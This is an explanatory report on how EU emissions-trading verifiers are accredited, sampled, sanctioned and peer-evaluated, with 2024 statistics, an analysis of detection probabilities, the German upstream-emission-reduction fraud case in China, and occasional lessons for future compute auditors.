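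Group 98 covers a type of data rather than an industry. A verifier needs accreditation in this group to check the figures that determine how many free allowances a plant receives. Under EA-6/03, the verifier can use group 98 only in industries for which it is also accredited.

An Irish firm would apply for accreditation in groups 1a, 1b, 6, 8 and 98 if it wanted to verify emissions from the cement plant, boilers, power stations and chemical works, and to check their data on free allowances.

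The European Commission appears to have last amended these rules in June 2025. The amendment split aviation, formerly group 12, into 12a for emissions and 12b for the other warming effects of flights. Any group 12 certificate that was valid on 31 March 2025 now counts as a 12a certificate. The amendment also extended group 98 to climate-neutrality reports, in which some plants show whether they have met the targets that part of their free allocation depends on. Assessors of firms that verify these reports now need to know the rules on them. Articles 45 to 53 did not change, so the steps from application to renewal are the same.

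### From application to certificate

Any company or other legal person established in a Member State may apply. The applicant sends the accreditation body its procedures, its competence criteria for staff, evidence that staff meet them, and its records on impartiality. It names its key people and technical experts and explains how it documents its work. The accreditation body can ask for anything else it needs, then plans the assessment, taking into account how complex the requested activity groups are and where the applicant intends to work.

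The assessors first review the firm's documents, then visit its office to read a sample of its verification files and check whether staff follow the written procedures. They also watch staff carry out real verifications, which is called witnessing. Article 48 requires the files, activities and staff they examine to be representative, but doesn't specify how many they must examine.

If the assessors find that the firm has broken a rule, it must correct the problem, or explain how it will, by the accreditation body's deadline. For example, they might discover that a new auditor had audited cement plants before anyone had watched her work on site. The firm could send an experienced colleague with her on her next site visit and have someone recheck her earlier work. The accreditation body decides whether this is enough, and may ask for proof that the firm has done what it promised or send assessors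 back to check.

Someone who did not carry out the assessment then decides whether to accredit the firm, as the 2008 regulation requires. Article 59 requires this person to know the emissions rules as well as an assessor does and to have enough experience to judge the case. An accredited firm receives a certificate that lists its activity groups and is valid for up to five years. A guide from European co-operation for Accreditation (2021) recommends giving the details in English as well as the national language, which helps a competent authority that receives an opinion from a foreign verifier.

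### Who sits on the assessment team

Every team has a lead assessor, who takes overall responsibility, and as many other assessors and technical experts as the job needs. Under Article 58, the team must include someone who knows the rules on monitoring emissions and can judge a verification in the kind of plant concerned. It must also include someone who knows the relevant national law and guidance. If the firm applies for group 98, the team needs someone who knows the rules on data for free allowances.

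Article 58 does not require these to be different people, so one versatile assessor could be the whole team for a firm that verifies only gas boilers. The Irish firm would be harder to assess, because few people know enough about both cement kilns and ammonia plants. The accreditation body can fill such gaps with technical experts, who work under the lead assessor's direction. These experts also need some understanding of verification, so an engineer who knows kilns but has never seen an emissions report would need some preparation to qualify.

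The requirement on data auditing is looser. An assessor must know how to audit data and information, but Article 59 accepts "access to a person" with that knowledge as an alternative to training. This seems a weak point, since EA describes verification as closer to auditing data than to auditing a management system. An assessor used to auditing management systems might confirm that the firm has a procedure for recalculating emissions but not notice that its auditor used the wrong formula.

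### New firms with no clients

Assessors cannot watch a firm verify an emissions report until an operator hires it, but operators have little reason to hire an unaccredited verifier. The regulation requires a verifier to be accredited when it issues its verification report, so it seems that a new firm with a willing client could do the work under observation and issue the report once accredited.

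EA-6/03 gives a firm with no clients another route to accreditation. The accreditation body may accredit the firm after an office assessment, without watching it carry out a verification, as long as the body also assesses the competence of the firm's people through records or interviews. The firm must then tell the body about all its verifications, early enough for assessors to attend the first, or one of the first, in each field. The assessors also review files from activity groups in which they have not watched a verification. If the first witnessed verification goes badly, the body may start the process of suspending or withdrawing the accreditation.

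This accreditation is provisional in practice, but EA-6/03 does not provide for a lesser certificate. The firm's first opinions count as much as those of a verifier with twenty years' experience, even if no assessor had seen the firm at work when it issued them. The risk is fairly small in an established profession, where a new firm can recruit experienced auditors from its competitors. But compute auditing is a new profession, so every firm would have to start this way.

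### Annual checks, renewal and new groups

The accreditation body must check the verifier within 12 months of issuing the certificate and every year after that, a process called surveillance. Each time, it visits the verifier's office, reviews files and watches some of the staff at work, then decides whether the accreditation should continue. If the Irish firm verifies a plant in Poland, the Irish body can ask the Polish one to watch the firm at work there.

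In March 2026, European co-operation for Accreditation (2026) told accreditation bodies that Article 50 of the regulation requires them to witness every firm at least once a year, without exception. They had evidently been unsure about this. The minimum numbers in EA-6/03 apply to the whole cycle, so a body might think that a firm with a narrow range of work needs watching only once or twice in five years.

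The accreditation body may also carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time. The verifier must report significant changes immediately, to help the body judge when one is needed. The departure of the Irish firm's only chemicals specialist would presumably count as a significant change.

Before the certificate expires, the body reassesses the firm and checks that the firm has covered its whole range of work during the cycle. If the firm has not verified any chemical plants in that time, the body must suspend, remove or decline to renew group 8, unless the firm shows that it has used the same skills elsewhere, for example under a related accreditation.

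A firm can also add groups during the cycle. The amount of extra checking depends on how similar the new work is to the old. If the Irish firm wanted to add oil refining, the body would have to assess the firm's competence and review at least one file. It would not have to watch the firm at a refinery, because EA puts refining in the same category as the chemical works the firm already verifies. If the firm wanted to add steel, the body would also have to watch it at work at a steel plant.

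### Witnessing, file review and clusters

EA calls these categories clusters. Each contains activity groups that require similar competence. Annex F of EA-6/03 sets out nine of them:

| Cluster | Activity groups | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1a, 1b, 7 | Burning fuel; making pulp and paper |
| B | 6 | Cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum |
| C | 2, 8 | Oil refining; bulk chemicals |
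| D | 3, 4, 5 | Coke, iron, steel, aluminium and other metals |
| E | 9 | Nitric acid, adipic acid and two related products |
| F | 10, 11 | Capture, transport and storage of carbon dioxide |
| G | 12 | Aviation |
| H | 98 | Data for free allowances |
| I | 99 | Activities that a Member State has added |

In each cycle, the accreditation body must witness at least one verification in every cluster the firm covers, except cluster I, where it decides case by case how to check the firm's work. It must also review at least one file in every activity group. If the firm covers group 1a or 1b, the body must review at least one file from those groups every year. If the firm has clients that measure emissions continuously with instruments instead of calculating them from fuel and materials, one of the verifications the body witnesses must be at one of their plants. A body that departs from the basic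 coverage rule must record its justification.

The table dates from 2022 and has no place for group 1c, for fuel suppliers, or for group 12b. EA says peer evaluations cover this document, but until EA updates it, each accreditation body has to decide where the new groups belong.

Witnessing and file review reveal different things. In witnessing, an assessor observes the verifier at the operator's site "without interfering". At the cement plant, the assessor could see whether the auditor inspects the scale that weighs the coal or takes the manager's word that it works. If the auditor overlooks the scale, the assessor should presumably note the mistake and raise it with the verifier afterwards rather than on the spot.

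In a file review, the assessor reads the record of one verification, from the first risk analysis to the final opinion, and checks that the people involved were competent. The file should show why the auditor tested the coal figures more thoroughly than the limestone figures, and what the firm's own reviewer thought of that choice. An assessor would learn little about either from a day at the plant, but a file will not usually show that an auditor avoided an awkward question.

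### Thirteen reports out of 600

The Irish firm's five activity groups fall into clusters A, B, C and H. If the firm verifies 120 reports a year, it will issue 600 opinions in a five-year cycle. The cluster rule requires four witnessed verifications in that time, but the annual rule raises the number to about five.

The assessors must also review a file from group 1a or 1b each year, which makes five files, enough to cover both groups. One file each from groups 6, 8 and 98 brings the minimum to eight. If none of these files comes from a verification that the assessors also watched, they see 13 of the 600 verifications, or about 2%.

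Suppose that the firm does 5% of its verifications badly, for example by failing to trace important figures back to their source. That makes 30 bad verifications in the cycle. Suppose also that the assessors choose their 13 at random and always recognise bad work. Each choice has a 95% chance of landing on a good verification, so the chance that all 13 are good is 0.95 multiplied by itself 13 times, which is about 51%. The probability of finding at least one bad verification is therefore:

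1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 0.49, or 49%

The chance of finding a bad verification depends heavily on how common they are at the firm. It would be 12% if 1% of the firm's verifications were bad, 75% if 10% were, and about 95% if 20% were.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

The calculation assumes that auditors work the same way whether or not an assessor is watching, which is unlikely. By 15 November each year, a verifier must send the accreditation body a schedule of its planned verifications, with the times, places, clients and names of the team members. By 31 December, the body must give the competent authorities a work programme with the expected dates of witnessing and the plants concerned. The regulation does not specify when the verifier must be told about the witnessing, but an assessor can hardly visit a cement works unannounced. EA-6/03 notes that some installations, such as offshore ones,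 restrict access.

Auditors who know that an assessor is coming will probably take more care. If they make no careless mistakes while being watched, assessors learn nothing about carelessness from the five witnessed verifications. They must then rely on the eight file reviews, which have a 34% chance of including at least one bad verification. Advance notice does much less to hide incompetence, because an auditor who does not know that limestone releases carbon dioxide in a kiln is unlikely to learn it in time for the visit. The firm could still send its best people to the jobs it expects assessors to watch, but the duty to assess a representative number of staff makes that harder to do for the whole cycle.

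The assessors also choose verifications by risk rather than at random. EA requires them to consider factors including the firm's experience, the size and complexity of its clients, and any feedback from competent authorities. If the verifications they choose are twice as likely as average to be bad, the chance of finding a bad one rises from 49% to 75%. But a sensible firm will give its largest and most complicated clients to its strongest auditors, so its worst work may be at small plants, which assessors looking for complexity and high emissions could miss. In that case, they would be less likely to find bad work than if they chose at random.

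The chance of finding bad verifications also depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the 30 bad ones are all of the firm's cement and glass work, because nobody there understands kilns. The assessors must witness one verification in cluster B and review one file in group 6, so they are certain to see bad work at least twice, and they will find the problem if they recognise it.

Or suppose the firm has 20 auditors with equal workloads, each working alone, and one of them does everything badly. If the assessors see 13 different auditors, they have a 65% chance of including that one. For the same number of bad verifications, then, assessors following these rules are more likely to find a weak department or auditor than mistakes scattered across the firm, which suits the purpose of accreditation.

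Finally, assessors miss some errors, because they see only part of the work on site and a file contains only what the verifier wrote down. If they recognised half of the bad verifications they looked at, the original 49% would fall to 28%. If auditors also made no mistakes while being watched, it would fall further, to 18%. The true figure is hard to estimate, because nobody records the errors that assessors overlook.

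However, the accreditation body also has evidence from outside these 13 verifications. Each year, the competent authority must send it relevant results from its own checks and inspections, including any breaches of the rules by the verifier. During office visits, the assessors also examine procedures that apply to all 600 verifications. If the firm had no procedure for testing data, the assessors should notice on their first visit, before they sample any verifications.

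### What a clean record is worth

A firm may still do a lot of bad work even if the assessors find nothing wrong in 13 verifications. Even with random selection and perfect assessors, a firm that did 20% of its verifications badly would pass all 13 about one time in 18. The sample alone therefore shows only that the firm is unlikely to do more than about a fifth of its work badly. The office visits and the coverage of every cluster give better grounds for confidence, because together they make it likely that the firm has sound procedures and at least some people who can do the work in each field.

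Assessors would be more likely to find bad verifications if they checked more of them. If 5% are bad, they would have to check 59 in five years, or about 12 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each of the 46 extra checks took two days at €1,200 a day (both invented figures), they would cost about €110,000 over the cycle, or €184 for each report the firm verifies. That is very little compared with the €1 million that a 2% error could be worth to the cement plant. Finding enough qualified assessors might be harder than paying for them. Most of the extra checks could be file reviews, which assessors can do outside the busy months before 31 March.

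Even 59 checks would provide little evidence about any one report. If the assessors chose at random, the cement plant's report for 2025 would have about a 2% chance of being among the 13 they look at now, and about a 10% chance if they looked at 59. If they did choose it, they would be judging the verifier's work, not the figure itself. A careful auditor may still miss a faulty scale, and a figure may be right even though the auditor was careless. A competent authority that doubts the figure can ask to see the verifier's internal file.

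## Complaints, sanctions and failures of accredited firms

The competent authority receives every verified report in its country and may notice a verifier's mistakes, but it cannot withdraw the verifier's accreditation. The accreditation body can, but it sees only a few of the verifier's verifications. The European Commission's Accreditation and Verification Regulation therefore requires the two to share what they know every year, and sets out what the accreditation body must do when a verifier breaks the rules.

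### The yearly exchange of information

The timetable in Articles 70 to 77 follows the reporting season. First, verifiers must submit their schedules of planned verifications by 15 November, and the accreditation body must send its work programme by 31 December to the competent authority of every country where its verifiers intend to work. The body must pass on any changes by 31 January. Each authority replies with anything the assessors need to know, such as new national guidance.

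By 1 June, after the season ends, the accreditation body sends the authority a management report. The report covers new accreditations, changes to existing ones, complaints, the reasons for any extraordinary assessments, and what the body did about problems the authority had raised. The body only has to summarise the results of its annual checks, so the authority might learn that a firm's auditors needed more training but not which plants they had visited.

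The competent authority must also write once a year, on no fixed date, to the body that accredited each verifier working in its country. It shares relevant results from checking emissions reports and inspecting plants, its conclusions from any internal verification files it has read, and any complaints received. This is probably the most useful part of the exchange, because the authority receives all of a firm's reports for that country, while the assessors in the earlier example saw about 2% of the firm's work.

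Much of this correspondence is international. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a statistical supplement to its yearly report on the carbon market, lists no Irish-accredited verifiers of industrial plants for 2024, but it lists five accredited in other countries that were active in Ireland. Ireland's EPA would therefore have sent its findings on those firms abroad.

If an accreditation body suspends a verifier, it must tell the authorities and accreditation bodies in every country where the firm is working, and tell them again if it lifts the suspension or an appeal overturns it. It must also record the suspension in a public database, where a cement plant's manager could check it before signing a contract.

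### How a finding becomes a complaint

Suppose the EPA inspects the cement plant in June 2026 and finds the faulty scale that took 12,000 tonnes off the plant's reported emissions. The error alone does not prove that the verifier did anything wrong. The European Commission's 2012 guidance tells authorities to report significant errors that the verifier has "unjustly missed", so the EPA has to find out how the verifier missed this one.

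The EPA asks for the verifier's file. If the auditor examined a convincing calibration certificate that later turned out to be forged, the verifier probably did its job. If nobody asked for a certificate, even though the verifier's own risk analysis listed the scale as a likely source of error, the EPA has evidence of a breach.

Under Article 73, the accreditation body must treat such evidence as a complaint. It then has three months to hear the verifier's side, decide whether the complaint is valid, act on it and reply to the EPA. If the EPA's letter arrives on 1 July, the reply is due by 1 October, the day after the plant's deadline for surrendering its allowances. The EPA can correct the plant's emissions figure under its own powers without waiting for the reply.

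Operators and "other interested parties" may complain too, and the same deadline applies. Some may object that a verifier was slow or too strict, so many complaints do not necessarily mean that verifiers are lax.

The procedure works only if the authority investigates the verifier's part in an error. A busy official who finds the faulty scale might correct the plant's figure and close the case. The accreditation body would then hear nothing about the verifier, unless the official thought the result "relevant" enough to include in the yearly letter.

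### What the accreditation body may do, and what it must do

An accreditation body can suspend a verifier's accreditation, reduce its scope or withdraw it. A reduction might stop a firm from verifying cement works while leaving it free to verify power stations. Article 54 makes some of these measures optional and others compulsory:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The verifier does not meet the regulation's requirements | The body may suspend, reduce or withdraw the accreditation |
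| The verifier has committed a serious breach, or has failed persistently and repeatedly | The body must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope |
| The verifier has broken other specific terms set by the accreditation body | The body must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope |
| The verifier has not put right the problem that led to a suspension | The body must withdraw the accreditation |
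| A senior manager, or someone on the verification staff, has been found guilty of fraud | The body must withdraw the accreditation |
| The verifier has intentionally given false information or concealed information | The body must withdraw the accreditation |
| The verifier asks for one of these measures | The body must agree |

If an auditor forgets once to ask for a calibration certificate, the accreditation body can choose how to respond, and it will probably just ask the firm to correct the problem. If the firm's auditors make the same mistake at plant after plant for years, the body must suspend the firm's accreditation or restrict its scope. If an auditor records having seen a certificate that the firm knows did not exist, the body must withdraw the accreditation.

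The accreditation body still has a lot of discretion, because Article 54 does not define a "serious" breach. The rule on fraud leaves less room for judgement, but it requires a finding of guilt, which may take years. The rule on false information does not mention a conviction, so the body could act on it sooner, but it would have to show that the firm acted intentionally. That is difficult when the evidence is a file the firm wrote itself.

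Article 54 doesn't provide for fines, so the accreditation body has no financial penalty to use between asking for corrections and restricting the firm's right to work. The article also doesn't cancel the opinions the firm has already given. Under the Commission's 2012 guidance, the competent authority deals with those opinions, and it must make its own conservative estimate of a plant's emissions if it finds that the verifier didn't follow the rules.

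The verifier can appeal, but the sanction takes effect as soon as the accreditation body notifies the verifier. A firm suspended on 1 March could win its appeal in September and still have lost the year's work, unless national law lets a court put the decision on hold. Clients still waiting for the firm's opinion would have 30 days to find another verifier, and any that failed would be unable to transfer allowances. An accreditation body that discovers a problem in February therefore has a reason to choose a milder measure or wait until April.

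### Sanctions in 2024

Article 21 of the ETS Directive requires Member States to report to the Commission every year on how they apply the system. The following counts come from the Commission's *Technical information* and cover 2024:

| | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers accredited for installations | 94 | 23 countries, led by Germany with 17 |
| Verifiers accredited for aviation | 17 | 9 countries, led by Germany with 5 |
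| Complaints about verifiers | 45 | Spain 21, Denmark 14, Germany 8, Romania 2 |
| Breaches by verifiers reported in the information exchange | 50 | Croatia 23, Finland 17, Bulgaria 6, Ireland 2, Norway 2 |
| Suspensions | 1 | Romania |
| Reductions in scope | 2 | Denmark, France |
| Withdrawals | 0 | None |

By the time they reported, the countries had resolved all 45 complaints and 37 of the 50 breaches. All 13 unresolved breaches were in Finland, which had resolved 4 of its 17, as well as 20 left over from earlier years. The European Commission (2025) reported two reductions in the scope of accreditation in 2023 and no suspensions or withdrawals. The Commission concluded that verifiers' compliance with the rules was high. It published its report covering 2025 on 9 November 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025*, 2026).

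The 2024 figures are incomplete. Italy is missing from every row on verifiers, even those for foreign firms. Since Italian plants also need verified reports, Italy must have left these questions blank, and the true number of verifiers is probably higher than 94. Cyprus did not send its report in time, so the Commission used the country's 2023 figures.

Countries also seem to count problems differently. Four countries reported complaints and five others reported breaches through the information exchange, but none reported both. Yet an accreditation body must treat evidence of a breach from a competent authority as a complaint, so some cases should appear in both rows. Croatia's 23 breaches and Spain's 21 complaints may have been similar kinds of cases. The European Commission amended the questionnaire behind these reports in June 2025 through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1162*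 (2025), so later answers may not be fully comparable with these.

The two reductions in scope may not have been sanctions. An accreditation body must reduce a firm's scope if the firm asks, for example because it has lost its only aluminium client, and the statistics do not separate such requests from sanctions.

### Good work or weak detection?

One suspension among at least 94 firms could mean that verifiers do their work well, that accreditation bodies rarely discover bad work, or that they discover it but prefer to have it corrected quietly.

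The sampling rules from the previous section allow a rough estimate of how many bad verifications assessors would find. The EU ETS had 8,704 installations in 2024, each of which needed a verified report. If verifiers did 5% of these verifications badly, there would be about 435 bad ones a year. If each of the 94 firms received 13 checks in five years, like the imaginary Irish firm, assessors would look at about 244 verifications a year, and about 12 of those would be bad. Most of the firms responsible would be caught only once, and would probably be allowed to correct the problem. A single suspension is therefore compatible with either hundreds of bad verifications a year or very few.

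Checks by competent authorities provide better evidence, because they cover many more reports. Fourteen countries told the Commission that they analysed every installation's emissions report in detail. Across all countries, authorities rejected only 14 verified reports from installations for non-compliance, and another 23 for other reasons. If verifiers were missing large and obvious errors, authorities that read every report should have found more of them. The low number of rejections suggests that most verifications are at least adequate.

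However, an authority reading a report in an office can miss a faulty scale that the verifier also missed. The depth of these checks also varies by country. Sweden analysed 5% of its reports in detail and Germany 27%. Germany is also not among the 18 countries that listed on-site inspections of installations as a way to ensure compliance. France accounted for 30 of the 37 rejections but reported no complaints about verifiers and no breaches by them. The French verifiers may have pointed out the problems, in which case they did their job. If they missed them, the authority should have told the accreditation body.

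The number of recorded problems may depend more on how hard a country looks for them than on how good its verifiers are. Denmark has three accredited verifiers for installations. It reported 14 complaints and closed another 36 from earlier years. Poland has eight such verifiers and reported no complaints. Danish verifiers are unlikely to be that much worse than Polish ones, so Denmark is probably more willing to record complaints. If governments judged accreditation bodies by these figures, they would reward the bodies that recorded the fewest complaints.

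A more reliable test would be to have a second verifier redo a random sample of verifications without seeing the first firm's conclusions. If 5% of verifications were bad, a sample of 200 should contain about ten bad ones. A government setting up a similar system for compute auditors could include this test from the start. The government would learn far more from it than from counting suspensions, especially in the early years, when there would be few auditors and perhaps no complaints.

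### Suspect climate projects in China

In 2024, German authorities began to suspect that accredited firms had approved climate projects that did not qualify for support or did not exist. The projects belonged to a German scheme, outside the EU ETS, for "upstream emission reductions" (UER). These are cuts in emissions made before crude oil reaches a refinery, for example by no longer burning off waste gas at a well. From 2020, oil companies could use such projects to help meet their climate targets for transport, according to Clean Energy Wire.

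The project's sponsor needed a private inspection body to validate the plan and verify the reductions afterwards. Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (UBA), then decided whether to approve the project and issue certificates for the reductions.

An EU ETS verifier checks how much a plant emitted, whereas a UER verifier had to check how much less an oilfield emitted than it would have without the project. Nobody can measure what would have happened otherwise, so the UER figure rested partly on assumptions. The cement plant's operator gains from reporting low emissions, but the plant's permit and approved monitoring plan make it hard to hide that it exists. A UER sponsor gained from reporting large reductions, and could in principle claim them for equipment that nobody had installed.

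The projects were also far from the authority that relied on their results. The EPA can drive to a cement plant and inspect it. UBA wanted to visit the Chinese sites with the local authorities, but needed China's permission. In both systems, the authority relied on accredited private firms. According to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, UBA had approved the Chinese projects without checks of its own because it trusted the inspection bodies.

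### Allegations and findings

The same Bundestag question mentions an e-mail from October 2023 warning of irregularities in one UER project. By summer 2024, UBA was reviewing 40 of the projects it had approved in China. Clean Energy Wire gave the total as 69 in one report and 60 in another. The public broadcaster ZDF alleged that more than a quarter were fake and put the value of the suspect projects at over €600 million. The environment minister, Steffi Lemke, said this was possibly a case of serious environmental crime.

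UBA filed a criminal complaint with the Berlin public prosecutor and hired an international law firm to visit the sites. Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024) reported in September that only five of the 21 projects it was examining had given the agency's representatives unlimited access. UBA's president, Dirk Messner, took the refusals as a strong sign that the sponsors either would not meet their obligations or did not really control the projects.

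In the same month, UBA refused to approve certificates for eight projects. It had found "serious legal and technical inconsistencies" in seven of them, and the eighth had started too early to qualify. These are the agency's own findings and do not establish that anyone committed fraud.

The prosecutors were investigating that question separately. In July 2024, ZDF had reported searches at three German inspection bodies: Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert Umweltgutachter and TÜV Rheinland Energy & Environment. The Umweltbundesamt's *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects* reports 17 suspects, all managing directors or employees of inspection bodies. The prosecutors suspected them of deceiving UBA's staff about whether projects existed, or at least whether they qualified. This was an initial suspicion against individuals, and the searches do not prove that they or their employers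 did anything wrong.

The same Clean Energy Wire report on Lemke's remarks raises the possibility that the inspection bodies were themselves deceived and had worked from false information. Investors may have been misled too. Stefan Schreiber, a board member of the German biofuel producer Verbio, recalls in DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024) that the Chinese company whose project he invested in had seemed very professional.

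Sponsors had provided financial security that the state could collect if certificates were wrong. In late 2024, the government told the Bundestag that UBA had not yet drawn on any of it because no case met the legal conditions, which required the agency first to establish that certificates it had already issued were incorrect. In December, DW and ZDF concluded from their own investigation that the projects were probably fake and part of a large scam. At the end of 2024, eight projects had been refused, others were still under review, and the allegations against the 17 suspects were still only suspicions.

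### What could the accreditation body have done?

DAkkS, Germany's only national accreditation body, accredits German inspection bodies. Its response to the affair is harder to trace than UBA's. For 2024, Germany reported eight complaints about EU ETS verifiers, all resolved, but no suspensions, withdrawals or reductions in scope. Those figures cover only EU ETS accreditation, so they would not show a measure limited to UER work.

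A conviction could nevertheless affect a firm's work in the EU ETS, because Article 54 does not require the fraud to involve an ETS report. If a court convicted a senior manager of the firm, or an employee who worked on ETS verifications, DAkkS would have to withdraw the firm's ETS accreditation.

DAkkS might have struggled to discover the problem through its ordinary checks. If an inspector accepted forged photographs and meter readings, the file could look complete to an assessor in Germany. Witnessing an inspection at the oilfield would have been a better test, but a dishonest sponsor could show the assessor a real site and claim certificates for others. The assessor would have had the best chance of finding the problem by noticing that inspectors had not visited a site, or had relied entirely on documents and contacts supplied by the sponsor.

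UBA could have made a simpler check before issuing any certificates by sending someone it had chosen itself to a random sample of the sites. When it sent its own representatives in 2024, sponsors refused to let them in, which gave UBA grounds for suspicion before it had examined any meters.

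## How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

DAkkS has no competitor in Germany, so its counterparts abroad are best placed to judge its work. About every four years, a team from other countries' bodies visits each national accreditation body, reads its files and watches its assessors. The next peer evaluation of DAkkS was due in the second half of 2026, according to EA (2026).

### The legal basis

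Article 10 of the 2008 regulation requires every national accreditation body to undergo peer evaluation, and each Member State must ensure that its body does so regularly. The evaluators must determine whether the body meets the regulation's requirements. The EU also requires clear criteria, an appeals procedure and publication of the outcome. Verifiers, operators and other interested parties may help supervise the system but have no right to take part in individual evaluations.

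Under Articles 13 and 14, the Commission recognises EA as the organisation that runs peer evaluation, and it may recognise only one such organisation at a time. The Commission can ask EA to write evaluation criteria or develop an accreditation scheme for a particular sector. It could presumably use this power to request a scheme for compute auditors.

Articles 65 and 66 of the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (European Union, 2018) add rules for emissions trading. Evaluators must check that the accreditation body has followed the required steps for accrediting verifiers, for watching them at work and for handling complaints. EA must set competence requirements for evaluators that are specific to emissions trading, so a team of experts on medical laboratories would not qualify. EA must also send the outcome of the evaluation to the competent authorities.

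If a national accreditation body falls short, its Member State is responsible for correcting the problem. EA cannot give the body orders, but it can suspend or remove it from the mutual recognition agreement.

### One evaluation from start to finish

EA-2/02, EA's main procedure for peer evaluation, sets out a timetable that starts a year before the visit (EA, 2022). EA is now revising both this document and EA-6/03, its instructions on emissions verifiers.

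| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 months before the visit | The body sends EA statistics on its work |
| At least 7 months before | EA's secretariat appoints the team |
| 6 months before | The body sends its schedule of planned assessments, and the team chooses which to watch |
| 3 months before | The body sends its documents and a detailed self-assessment |
| The visit | The team works at the body's office and watches assessments, preferably within one week |
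| Within 2 months afterwards | The team sends a draft report |
| Within 1 month of the draft, or 3 months for a new field | The body explains how it will correct each failing |
| Within 1 month of that reply | The team leader accepts the plan or asks for changes |
| Within 1 month of the last step | The leader submits the final report |
| Within 3 weeks of the final report | Four members of EA's council review it |
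| Within 30 days of the review | The council decides |

If everyone takes the full time allowed, the council decides on a regular re-evaluation about seven months after the visit, plus however long the corrections take.

The evaluators normally work for other national accreditation bodies. They need at least three years' experience as assessors and must complete EA's training, and most serve as trainees first. A team should include no more than one person from each country. Evaluators may not join a team if they or their employer have given the body being evaluated specific advice or training on its procedures in the past three years. EA should not appoint the same leader for two full evaluations in a row, and most of the team should be new each time.

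The body under evaluation pays for the team's travel, hotels and meals, but EA's operating grant compensates for the evaluators' working days. An evaluator, unlike a verifier, therefore does not risk losing a paying customer by being strict.

Before the visit, the team leader spends three to five days reading, and the other members spend two to four. At the accreditation body's office, the team interviews staff, reads files and checks whether the body sends suitable people to each assessment. The records should show, for example, if an assessor with no knowledge of kilns judged a verifier of cement plants. EA's *Guidance on file review during a peer evaluation process*, published in July 2026, explains how to select, review and report on files.

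### Nobody watches the assessor at the plant

For each field, the standard programme includes at least one day in the accreditation body's office and two days watching its assessors. In most fields, evaluators can follow the assessors wherever they go, but for verification, EA-2/02 limits them to watching at the verifier's office.

This restriction is understandable, because a cement plant already has to accommodate the verifier's auditor and an assessor observing the auditor, and its manager might object to a third visitor. But it means that evaluators do not see the assessors' most revealing work. If the auditor ignores the scale that weighs the coal and the assessor fails to notice, the scale will not appear in the assessor's notes, and the evaluator will have no reason to ask about it.

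Evaluators also see few of the records. Suppose an accreditation body oversees ten verifiers and checks each one 13 times in five years, as in the earlier example. It will carry out about 104 checks between peer evaluations. If assessors did 5% of those checks badly and an evaluator reads the records of ten checks, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is bad, and the evaluator would still have to recognise it from the paperwork.

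### From findings to a decision

At the closing meeting, the team gives the body a signed list of findings. These include non-conformities, which are failures to meet a requirement that the body has to correct, and comments, which are possible improvements. If the team has lost all confidence in the body, it reports to the council's management group at once, without waiting for corrections.

Evaluators and the accreditation body they are evaluating may disagree about what a standard means. EA (2022) describes a separate process for these disagreements, which involves one of EA's technical committees. This should stop a single evaluator from imposing a personal interpretation on a whole country.

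The council has a representative from each of EA's members, and all 44 signatories of the mutual recognition agreement may vote. Neither the body under evaluation nor anyone on the evaluation team may vote on that case. The council can also decide by online ballot, but EA (2022) requires it to discuss the report at a meeting if at least a quarter of members vote no, abstain or ask for a discussion.

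The council can renew the body's status for four years, or attach conditions such as progress reports, an extra visit or an earlier re-evaluation. In serious cases it can suspend the body, normally for up to six months, or remove it from the agreement.

An accreditation body can appeal, and EA changes its public list of signatories only if the appeal fails. A verifier has less protection because its suspension takes effect as soon as its accreditation body notifies it.

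EA publishes the decision and the fields it covers, but generally not the report, so an operator can find out that an accreditation body passed but usually not what the evaluators criticised. The accreditation body may share its report with interested parties once EA has removed the names of firms and assessors, and the recipients must keep it confidential.

New signatories normally have their first re-evaluation after two years. EA can evaluate an accreditation body in a field only after that body has accredited at least one firm in it, so the first verifier in a country may start work before anyone has checked its accreditor in that field.

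The rules are looser for some specialised work within a field that EA has already evaluated. For sub-fields of the worldwide recognition arrangement, an accreditation body can usually declare that it has started the work and met the conditions, and evaluators then examine the work at their next regular visit. Compute auditing could start this way under ISO/IEC 17029, the general standard for verifiers, unless a law required an evaluation first.

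### The special programme of 2013

When the EU's common rules for verifiers took effect in 2013, no accreditation body had passed a peer evaluation for emissions verification. EA ran a two-year programme to change this, with a grant from the Commission's climate department. It trained experts at a workshop in March 2013, drew up a special evaluation programme with transitional arrangements, and set up a network of contacts in the national accreditation bodies. EA (2025) lists a separate procedure for these evaluations, EA-0/11, whose title still refers to the 2012 regulation.

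All 25 bodies that applied joined the agreement for verification. EA calls the programme "a great success story", and it did quickly give governments a common system, but it is harder to tell from a 100% pass rate how demanding the evaluations were.

Many of the evaluations appear to have been short, judging by the figures in EA's report on 2016. EA carried out only 24 on-site evaluations across all fields in 2013 and 2014, but its council discussed 61 reports in those years. It discussed 12 in 2012 and 10 in 2015. EA probably admitted many of the 25 bodies mainly on documents or brief checks, and left the fuller examination to their next regular visit. A new scheme for compute auditors would face the same pressure to admit bodies before examining them fully, because governments would want recognised accreditors before there was much accreditation work to evaluate.

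### What the evaluators find

EA planned 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June. The table shows the findings from four earlier years. The 2016 figure includes 61 "concerns", which are weaknesses that could become non-conformities. EA's later reports do not count concerns separately.

| Year | Evaluations | Working days | Findings requiring corrective action | Per 100 working days | Comments |
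|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 19 | 1,138 | 135 | 11.9 | 49 |
| 2021 | 25 | 1,764 | 239 | 13.5 | 193 |
| 2023 | 14 | 940 | 93 | 9.9 | not given |
| 2025 | 17 | 1,123 | 106 | 9.4 | 128 |

Working days are a better basis for comparison than the number of evaluations, because an evaluation can range from a check on one new field to an examination of everything an accreditation body does. EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026) even counts two progress reports from Iceland among that year's 17 evaluations.

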